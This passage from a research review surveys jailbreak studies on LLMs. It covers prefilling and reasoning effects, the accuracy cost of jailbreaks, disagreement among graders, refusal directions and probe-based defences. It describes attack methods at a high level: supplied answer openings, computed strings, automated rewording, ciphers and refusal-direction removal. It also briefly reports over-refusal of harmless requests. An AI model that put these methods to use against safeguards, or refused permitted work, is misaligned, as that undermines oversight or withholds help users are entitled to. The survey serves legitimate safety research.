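Agreement at each cut may not rule out every effect of later reasoning, because a model could comply consistently at 20% and refuse consistently at 100%. In another test, Ri and colleagues found places where the reasoning turned from favouring refusal to favouring an answer, or the reverse, and sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each turn. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning samples contained such a turn, depending on the model. 71–92% of the turns made no statistically significant difference to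 the answers. The rest nearly always moved the answers in the direction of the turn, so later reasoning can affect the answers, but it usually didn't.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that answers vary much less once the researchers fix a particular piece of reasoning, and infers that the model doesn't decide entirely before it starts to reason. Though they may seem to disagree, this finding and the previous one can both be true if the opening of the reasoning settles most of what was still undecided.

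Ri and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning on and off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three of the models tended to answer more requests with reasoning on, harmless as well as harmful, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Qwen3-8B was one of the three, which fits Yang's result for that model and suggests that reasoning had made it more willing to answer in general.

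More reasoning can also make a model safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a model on requests whose harmful purpose was spread across a long text. Safe answers rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The model had to piece the purpose together before it could refuse, so extra reasoning may have helped it recognise the harm. But the paper acknowledges that the effort setting may also affect the style of the response and how the model applies its safety rules. By contrast, in a pilot test on one open model in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), refusals were less reliable at the longest of three reasoning lengths, but the researchers had changed the prompt to get the extra reasoning.

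What a model reasons about first seems to matter much more than how long it reasons. When Yang began the reasoning with a statement about checking safety, the success rate of the computed-string attack on Qwen3-8B fell from 26.0% to 0.6%. Ri and colleagues tested a similar statement from another research group on Olmo-3-7B-Think, using both harmful and harmless requests. Harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%, so the statement mostly made the model refuse more often, whether or not the request was harmful.

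Ri and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that reasoning length by itself has no general effect on refusals. But they used open models of moderate size, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### The first few words of an answer

The beginning of an answer matters even more. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training often teaches a model to open with a refusal but changes little about what it would write after any other opening.

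Qi and colleagues tested small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Such an opening is nearly enough on its own to prevent harmful answers. When the researchers started the reply with a short refusal, the rate of harmful answers from the Llama 2 without safety training fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

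To see where the training had changed the model, they took harmful answers and gave both versions the text up to a certain token. Then they compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v)).

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to v as the k-th token of the answer, and Q(v) is the corresponding probability for the version without safety training. Dₖ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

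Suppose an answer to a soufflé request can continue in only two ways, with a refusal or with the recipe. At the first token, the trained version gives the refusal 95% and the other version gives it 10%, so

D₁ = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0.

Twenty tokens later, the eggs are already in two bowls, and the versions assign refusal probabilities of 12% and 10%. The divergence is now about 0.002, so the training barely affects what comes next. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma, with high divergence over the first few tokens and much lower divergence afterwards.

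They then supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained Llama 2 continue. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, and doubling the supplied text from 20 tokens to 40 added only 0.9 percentage points. A longer answer therefore didn't gradually weaken the refusal, at least over this range. The test doesn't show what happens after ten pages, and it has no bearing on the padded answers in Anthropic's bounty, which earned points from a grader.

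Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse partway through an answer. People who write training examples don't usually begin a harmful recipe and then refuse to finish it. When training scores the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces half a recipe to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) give mathematical arguments that the training signal concentrates on early tokens. Qi and colleagues' experiment with refusal openings suggests an intuitive reason. Even a model without safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later words teach it little.

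Their remedy was to train on the examples that ordinary data lack. Each one consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The training minimises

L = α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)], with α = 0.2.

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and E is the average over examples. The first term rewards the model for returning to a refusal after a harmful start. The second keeps the model useful by training it on harmless requests x′ with the original model's answers y′. In half of the safety examples k was 0, which made them ordinary refusals, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.

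| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed string added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for choosing words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence on later tokens rose too, which suggests the training worked as intended. On a general test of usefulness, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. That test wasn't designed to detect false refusals of borderline questions. Such refusals rose sharply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model to refuse past-tense requests. The computed string still worked almost one time in five, and an attacker able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo the protection.

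None of these attacks used rewording, but deeper safety training might also help against it, because the model could still stop once the recipe began to appear in its output.

Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the words of an unsafe answer. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it decides how to respond. Training then changes the model most around that decision, instead of mostly in the first few tokens, as it usually does. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep safety training as an open problem.

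*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a long harmful answer can even make the harm easier for a model to detect. The model's internal signs of harm became clearer as the answer grew, but they were hard to find in the words of the answer itself and showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model apparently had internal information that its answer was harmful, but in ordinary use it kept writing.

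## How much a jailbroken answer is worth, and how graders misjudge it

A jailbroken model can still give instructions that don't work, and a simple attack success rate would count them as a success. It is hard to measure how often this happens on dangerous subjects, because only an expert can tell a sound answer from one that is merely plausible, and outsiders rarely have a helpful-only model to compare it with.

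Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by forbidding models to answer questions on harmless subjects. They tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks covering biosecurity, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Every question had a known answer, so they could mark the jailbroken answers right or wrong.

### Forbidden arithmetic

The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. They gave versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, and also trained the two smaller versions on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on Anthropic's safety training and had a language model rewrite arithmetic problems to mention something forbidden while keeping the same numbers and logic. A parallel set mentioned unicorns and magic potions instead, to check that a strange setting didn't cause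 mistakes by itself.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 99.6% of arithmetic problems under the instruction and 95.5% after the training. Claude refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. Learning to refuse did not visibly harm performance in other subjects. A small Llama scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions after it was trained to refuse mathematics, compared with 83.6% before.

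The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B.

B is the model's accuracy without safeguards. J is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Suppose a model without safeguards gets 160 out of 200 questions right in an exam on soufflés, so B is 80%. With safeguards and under a jailbreak, the same model refuses 100 questions and answers the other 100, 60 of them correctly. J is then 60%, and the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%.

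Counting the refusals as wrong answers would make J 30% and the tax 62.5%, but that tax would reflect both how often the jailbreak works and how good its answers are. Leaving the refusals out can also skew the tax, because the 100 answered questions may be easier or harder than the rest. This matters most for jailbreaks that seldom work. One of the eight jailbreaks, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, got answers to fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions in one test.

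### From almost no loss to 92%

That long prompt of examples caused one of the smallest losses of accuracy among the jailbreaks. The loss was also small when the model was retrained to answer again, and a new instruction that cancelled the ban caused none. Since these methods recovered nearly all the original accuracy, the losses under other jailbreaks must come from the jailbreaks themselves.

Automated rewording reduced accuracy the most. In a method called PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the prompt until another classifies the result as a successful jailbreak. In the main test, PAIR cut the large Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic by 91%. The model normally got 93.9% of these problems right, so under PAIR it must have got only about 8% right. The largest loss in the study was 92%, also in mathematics.

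Some of that loss may come from rewrites that changed the problem, much as participants in Anthropic's bounty drifted away from the questions they had to answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because TAP, a related method, had instructions to leave the core of each question unchanged and still cut accuracy on the hardest competition problems by over 40%. Translating the problems into other languages, the only obfuscation among the eight methods, also cut accuracy by over 40%.

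Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, yet the largest accuracy loss for any jailbreak on that model was 26%. Losses weren't consistently larger on harder problems either.

The biosecurity and mathematics figures are not directly comparable. The biosecurity questions had four answer choices, so a model that had lost all its knowledge could still score about 25% by guessing. From an original accuracy of 79.2%, a drop to that score would be a tax of only 68%. Arithmetic problems have no options to guess from, so the tax can be much higher.

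### Claude Opus 4 under two obfuscation attacks

Allowing for guessing also matters when judging the obfuscation attacks that led Anthropic to redesign its filters. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4, using the four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Both attacks split the request into pieces and disguised the answer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Jailbreak tax | Share of above-guessing accuracy lost |
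|---|---|---|---|
| No obfuscation | 74.2% | – | – |
| First attack | 32.3% | 56% | 85% |
| Second attack | 49% | 34% | 51% |

Under the first attack, Opus 4 did little better than random guessing. A person who wanted a recipe would have no list of options to choose from, so the last column is probably a better guide to how much obfuscation worsens the answers an attacker gets. But neither attack put the answer in a private vocabulary, so the test doesn't show how much that kind of disguise would worsen it.

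### Why a high tax is no lasting protection

These losses depend on the model as well as the jailbreak, so a developer can't assume that an attacker who gets past the safeguards will end up with a much weaker model. Zhu and colleagues measured the losses on five multiple-choice science benchmarks and averaged them over their 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as it could, lost only 7.7%.

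Nikolić and colleagues had found that jailbreaks reduced a larger Llama's accuracy about as much as a smaller one's. This may not conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result. The largest Llama scored 95.1% on the arithmetic problems and the middle one 93.9%, so the top two models in the study differed little in ability. The two studies also used different jailbreaks. Many of those that Zhu and colleagues used were ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding.

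An attacker can also keep the loss of accuracy below average. Anyone who knows the answers to a few hard questions in the same field can try several jailbreaks on them and keep the one that reduces accuracy least. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues found that the versions that fooled the classifier best did no more damage to the answers than the others did.

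Averaged over the jailbreaks, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker could therefore get better answers from a jailbroken new model than from an older one with no safeguards to overcome. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

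The tax hasn't disappeared, though. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore make jailbroken models look more useful than they would be on a long practical project.

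Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly). Zhu and colleagues use the added length as a rough measure of complexity. Complexity seems to explain the loss better than length itself, because the long prompt full of examples in the earlier study reduced accuracy very little.

### Six graders on the same answers

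The tax is easy to measure when the answers are known. When a forbidden question has no answer key, a person or a program has to judge each reply, and the cheapest method is to search it for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 phrases, is at least ten characters long and isn't an error message. The researchers could apply this test to about 215,000 replies at no cost, but it counts an evasive reply as a success and a full recipe that opens with an apology as a refusal.

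More elaborate graders count fewer successes, but they also differ on which jailbreaks work. Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal-phrase matching with a trained classifier and with a language model that followed written scoring rules. Averaged over their eight jailbreaks and three models, the success rate was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the language model. For a jailbreak that wraps the request in science fiction, the classifier found no successes, while the language model counted 37.3%. For translated requests, the classifier counted 62.7% and the language model almost none.

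Such gaps don't show which grader is right. To find out, Mu (2026) ran six widely used graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The first set has 400 answers from four older models, labelled by three people who agreed well but not perfectly. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, and human labellers judged 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders rely on a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that any difference between them would come from their methods.

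A grader called JADES matched the human label most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It breaks the forbidden question into smaller questions, weights them and scores the answer on each. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. It checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. HarmBench, a classifier trained for this purpose, matched 88.3% of the first set. JailbreakBench, which uses a language model's single overall verdict, matched 85.5% of the second.

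Mu compares the graders with people and not with one another, but the results set limits on how often two of them disagreed. When there are only two possible verdicts, two graders disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If they get shares a and b of the answers wrong, their rate of disagreement d must satisfy

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b.

Of the 330 answers in the second set, JADES misjudged 16 and JailbreakBench misjudged 48. Their verdicts must therefore have differed on between 32 and 64 answers, or roughly one in ten to one in five.

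A success rate can hide most of these errors, because wrongly counted successes partly offset missed ones. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench counted about 85 successes in the second set, fairly close to the 73 in the human labels, but about 30 of the 85 were wrong and it missed about 18 real ones. With another jailbreak the errors might not offset each other, and a researcher who saw only the total couldn't tell.

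The ranking calls for some caution. JADES and the first set of answers come from the same developers, whose idea of success may have shaped both. But JADES did just as well on the second set, which came from a rival grader's developers. Both sets are in English, and most of the models are several years old.

Newer and more varied jailbreaks seem to be harder to grade. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the best-balanced combination of graders tested passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Encoded answers and stories were especially hard to grade, for trained people as well as for programs.

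With error rates that high, a measured success rate says little about the true one. If a true share h of a model's answers is harmful, the grader will report

0.836h + 0.379(1 − h).

A model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would appear to do so 42.5% of the time. One that gives them 30% of the time would appear to do so 51.6% of the time, so a tripling of the true rate would look like an increase of about a fifth. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore warns against treating the absolute rates as precise and grades each system against a fixed reference. This works if the grader makes the same errors on every system, but it would work less well if one model tended to answer in stories and another in plain lists.

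Another precaution is to count a success only when several graders agree. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that take several turns, required three graders to agree. Success rates fell, as expected under a stricter rule, but they fell most for jailbreaks originally scored by lenient yes-or-no graders. Part of those jailbreaks' apparent lead had therefore come from the grading.

### Does a longer answer get a higher score?

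Long answers did well in the bounty because of how its rubric awarded points. A language model that gives an overall score might rate them highly for a different reason, if it treats length as a sign of thoroughness. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate answers to 500 ordinary questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the answers were padded without adding information. The average ratings changed only slightly, rising from 7.06 to 7.24 for Llama 2 and from 6.37 to 6.58 for Vicuna, but falling from 7.65 to 7.37 for Qwen3.

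Graders are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. *Judging the Judges* included pairs made up of a complete answer and a version cut short. All five model graders, including the one that otherwise leaned towards shorter answers, chose the complete answer in 88–100% of cases. A grader with no length preference would need to tell whether a shorter answer lacks content or only padding.

The most direct test of whether padding affects safety scores is a control experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. The researchers paired each harmful request with either a short refusal or a longer one padded without adding content. A language model scored the replies from 1 (safest) to 5. Both kinds of refusal scored 1, so the padding brought no advantage.

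Padding could hardly have improved the terse refusals' scores, because they were already the best possible. The control shows that padding didn't make a refusal look harmful, but it didn't test long replies that neither refuse nor help, such as the pages on meringues and gratins that passed the soufflé rubric. To test for the bias that matters in jailbreak research, someone would have to pad replies of that kind and see whether their harm scores rose.

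The same researchers also looked at 998 refusals that their models had actually written, which ran from 6 to 95 words. Longer refusals tended to get slightly higher harm scores, but the correlation was only 0.208, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores. Because 96.3% of the refusals got the safest score, the correlation depends on the few dozen that did not. Those may have scored worse because a long explanation has more room to mention something harmful, not because the grader penalized length itself.

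### One soufflé answer, three graders

Suppose a jailbroken model answers the soufflé question with a confident recipe. The first steps are sound: separating four eggs, making a white sauce, buttering the dish, adding salt and whisking the whites until stiff. But the next two steps, beating the whites hard into the boiling sauce and baking the mixture at 90 °C for two hours, would produce a dense custard.

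StrongREJECT turns its ratings into a score with the formula

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The recipe is highly specific, so s is 5. A grader with little knowledge of cooking might set c at 4, while one that detects the mistakes might set it at 2.

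| Grader | What it checks | Result for the bad recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | Whether a listed phrase appears | No phrase found, so a success |
| Twelve-item soufflé rubric | How many items the answer mentions | 6 items, with a pass mark of 5, so a success |
| Language model that misses the mistakes | Refusal, specificity, convincingness | 0.875, so a success |
| Language model that notices the mistakes | Refusal, specificity, convincingness | 0.625, so a success |

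All the graders pass a recipe that doesn't work. Even the grader that detects the mistakes passes it, because full marks for detail (s) offset the low rating on the other scale (c). With s at 5, the recipe would fail only if c were 1.

A sound grader therefore has to check correctness separately, so that detail can't make up for a wrong answer. This is the hardest part because it requires knowledge of the subject. Nguyen and colleagues had the same three small models rate answers with inserted reasoning errors. Qwen3's average rating fell from 8.33 to 3.80, but Llama 2's fell only from 7.88 to 6.76. A researcher can run this kind of check before trusting a grader. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a grader that searches the web before it decides, which would probably catch the wrong oven temperature. For dangerous subjects, a search may not find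 a reliable answer, and a specialist may still have to check.

Specificity matters because general remarks about egg foam don't amount to a recipe. The grader in the same study counts an answer as a jailbreak only if it gives help that someone could act on, and adding a disclaimer doesn't change the result. The details also have to be important ones. Under a weighted scheme like JADES's, preparing the ingredients might count for 20% of the score, combining them for 50% and baking for 30%. If the grader marked the last two steps wrong, the bad recipe would score 0.2, below the 0.25 that JADES requires for a success.

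The grader must also compare the answer with the original question, not the disguised prompt. This choice greatly changed the results in Hong and colleagues' test. If the answer is a story about clouds in a warm valley, the grader may need the disguised prompt to decode it, but should then mark the decoded text against the question about soufflés.

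## Do the families work the same way inside a model?

Role play, ciphers and verse can all get a model to give the same answer it would normally refuse to give. If they all did this by switching off one internal signal, a developer could monitor that signal and catch every jailbreak, including new ones. If they worked in different ways, a safeguard built against known jailbreaks might miss the next one. This matters to developers such as Anthropic that already use probes as filters. Length exploitation in the strict sense is outside this question because it works on the grader, not the model.

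Researchers need access to a model's activations to look for such a signal, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

### Training on some methods, testing on others

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 jailbreak methods, including role play, verse, ciphers, translation and long prompts full of examples, to 300 harmful requests. With the 300 plain requests included, that made 10,800 attempts. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and an automated grader marked each answer as harmful or not.

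Kirch and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed. They used only the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The linear probe, like Anthropic's, takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can only add up evidence for and against success. Two non-linear probes, a small neural network and a small transformer, can also learn how patterns combine, such as when one matters only if another is present.

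Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn, then tested their probes on the missing method. If every method worked by lowering one refusal signal, a probe trained on role play and verse would learn to detect that signal, and so should recognise a successful cipher without training on ciphers. A probe that had only learned which role-play prompts tend to work would fail on ciphers.

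| Model | Seen methods, linear | Seen methods, neural network | Seen methods, transformer | Held-out methods, averages for the three probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 75% | 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 81% | 81% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 87% | 88% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 81% | 79% | 41–51% |

The probes' accuracy fell on every model, and on Qwen2.5 it was no better than chance. None of the three kinds of probe did best on all five models. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

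The fall in scores on unseen methods may exaggerate how different the methods are. One reason is that the high scores on seen methods may come partly from recognising the method. On Ministral, one role-play prompt succeeded more than 90% of the time, while text encodings had the lowest success rates, so a probe could score well by telling the methods apart, without detecting anything about refusal.

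A held-out jailbreak method can also shift all of a probe's scores. Suppose that on known methods the probe scores successful jailbreaks at 3 and failed ones at 1, with a threshold of 2. A new method adds 2 to every score, so successes get 5 and failures get 3. The probe now predicts success every time. If only 10% of the attempts succeed, its accuracy is 10%, even though it still ranks every success above every failure.

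Something like this may have happened on Llama 3.2, where no method succeeded more than about 14% of the time. The held-out tests seem to have used all 300 attempts with each method, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes were right 55–64% of the time, so most of their errors were false alarms. Either a shifted threshold or a probe that had learned the wrong cues would produce that pattern. A measure based on ranking would help distinguish them.

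Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect. The test also provides little evidence about standard text encodings, which were probably not among the held-out methods because they rarely worked on any of the five models.

To check that the probes picked up features that affect behaviour, the researchers used them to alter activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. The unaltered models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Pushing activations towards what the neural-network probe associated with success raised compliance to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, raising compliance to 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%. Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. However, the linear method added one fixed vector,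 while the neural-network method adjusted each activation repeatedly, so the difference may come partly from the procedure.

### What a refusal direction is

The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an older paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled whether the model refused.

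The activations at a given layer and token can serve as the coordinates of a point. The space of all such points is called activation space, and a direction is an arrow in it. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests (μ) and for harmless ones (ν), then took the difference and scaled it to length 1:

r = μ − ν, u = r / ‖r‖.

The projection of a point x onto this direction measures how far x extends along it:

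p = x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + …

This example uses two coordinates, though real models have thousands. Suppose the average for forbidden soufflé requests is (5, 4) and the average for harmless cookery questions is (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). A plain soufflé request at (5, 5) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and an omelette question at (2, 1) has a projection of 2. If a disguised soufflé request is at (4, −1), its projection is 1.6, so by this measure it looks like a question about omelettes.

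Subtracting the projection removes the signal and leaves everything else unchanged:

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

For the plain soufflé request, this gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0. When Arditi and colleagues did this throughout a model, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the vector r had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

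These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the signal and the behaviour changed too. But one set of results suggests the direction isn't the only thing that controls refusal. With the direction permanently removed, Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no standing instructions, but only 4.4% with its default ones. Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model complied with nearly 80% either way.

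It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, although the refused prompts are probably more harmful on average too.

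The paper tested only one jailbreak's effect on the refusal direction. It added a computed string to 128 harmful requests on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reduced the projection onto that direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left the projection high, so the extra length alone was not responsible. With the computed string, the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The string belongs to none of the three families, so rewording or a cipher may work differently.

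### Similar changes with different causes

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared types of jailbreak directly. They computed a vector for each type that summarises its effect on a model's activations, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, though prompts that ask for an encyclopedia-style article were less similar to the rest. The overlap is substantial, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually score close to 0. But it is far from complete, since at a similarity of 0.5 only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Some of the overlap may reflect the extra instructions that many jailbreaks wrap around a request.

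Ball and colleagues then subtracted one type's vector while a model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. This worked best on Qwen 14B, which consistently refused prompts it had previously answered. Subtracting a single vector can therefore restore refusals for several types of jailbreak, but this doesn't show that those jailbreaks had disabled refusal in the same way, because a strong enough push towards refusal will make a model refuse even a question about yoga.

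*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. It examined computed strings, persuasion and ready-made prompt templates, and found that some of these jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

*HARC* (2026) found a different pattern in each of three jailbreaks. A role-play persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active. PAIR, the automated rewording method, suppressed only the harm signal. A request disguised as computer code suppressed both. The PAIR result is surprising if refusal depends on a single direction, because the refusal signal was still active. But *HARC* derives its directions differently from the way Arditi and colleagues do, so the two refusal signals may not be the same thing.

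Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper explains this as a shared core with additions specific to each kind. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues also found families of directions in 2025 that could each control refusal.

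Work on transfer between models may add less support for a common mechanism than it first appears to. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied 20 open models, which make 380 pairs when each direction of transfer is counted separately. It measured how similar two models were by checking whether each of 10,000 ordinary prompts had the same 100 nearest neighbours in both models' activation spaces. Jailbreaks transferred well between all the very similar pairs, but strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar pairs.

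This finding is about one jailbreak working on several models, whereas Kirch and colleagues asked whether several jailbreaks work in the same way on one model. Both results can be true, because two models that process text similarly may share one weakness to role play and a different one to ciphers. Models from the same developer may also share training data, which could explain why they process text similarly and why jailbreaks transfer between them.

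### One defence against seven kinds of jailbreak

A defence can be useful without resolving any of this, provided it restores refusals whatever the cause. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested one that doesn't rely on a refusal direction chosen in advance. It monitors attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes each new one. TERM measures how widely the attention is spread:

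H = −(1 / ln K) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

K is the number of earlier tokens considered, and pᵢ is the share of attention on token i. H is 1 if the attention is spread evenly and 0 if it all falls on one token. TERM compares H during the answer with H during the prompt and converts a lasting increase into a control value C between 0 and 1. It then multiplies one layer's contribution to the activations by

ω = 1 − βC, with a lower limit of −1.

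With β = 9, a C of 0.05 reduces the layer's contribution to 55% of its normal size. A C of 0.2 multiplies the contribution by −0.8, which reverses its sign and leaves it at 80% of its normal size.

Dang and colleagues tested every defence on a given model with the same attack prompts, so no defence did better because its prompts were easier. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer had blocked the harmful aim. The table gives the percentage of attempts blocked, first without a defence and then with TERM.

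| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | 57 → 89 | 92 → 100 | 6 → 83 |
| Automatically written readable prompts | 30 → 99 | 47 → 99 | 31 → 84 |
| Ciphers | 0 → 99 | 0 → 97 | 0 → 100 |
| Computed strings | 60 → 100 | 88 → 100 | 90 → 92 |
| Mixed collection from Wei and colleagues | 61 → 98 | 46 → 96 | 57 → 87 |
| Translation | 22 → 97 | 14 → 99 | 1 → 90 |
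| Rewritten requests nested in scenarios | 37 → 97 | 3 → 98 | 27 → 89 |

TERM also reduced refusals of harmless borderline requests on all three models, for example from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama 3.1, so it didn't block jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything.

Rival defences can protect unevenly against different kinds of jailbreak. One, which adds a fixed steering vector when a prompt meets a set condition, blocked every role-play attempt on Llama 3.1 but none of the ciphers. AdaSteer, which also uses predefined directions but adjusts its strength along two of them for each prompt, blocked 82% of the ciphers and 92% of attempts overall. On Gemma 2, another steering method, AlphaSteer, blocked more than TERM across the six kinds of jailbreak that both had faced (99% against 89%), but it refused 20.8% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 5.2% for TERM.

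TERM was much less consistent on other models, especially against rewritten requests nested in scenarios.

| Model | Ciphers blocked | Translations blocked | Nested rewording blocked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% → 98% | 6% → 54% | 19% → 29% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97% → 100% | 15% → 83% | 10% → 84% | 12.6% → 12.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% → 96% | 42% → 48% | 10% → 14% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
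| Qwen3 14B | 94% → 97% | 54% → 69% | 24% → 21% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92% → 96% | 71% → 89% | 30% → 34% | 2.0% → 2.5% |

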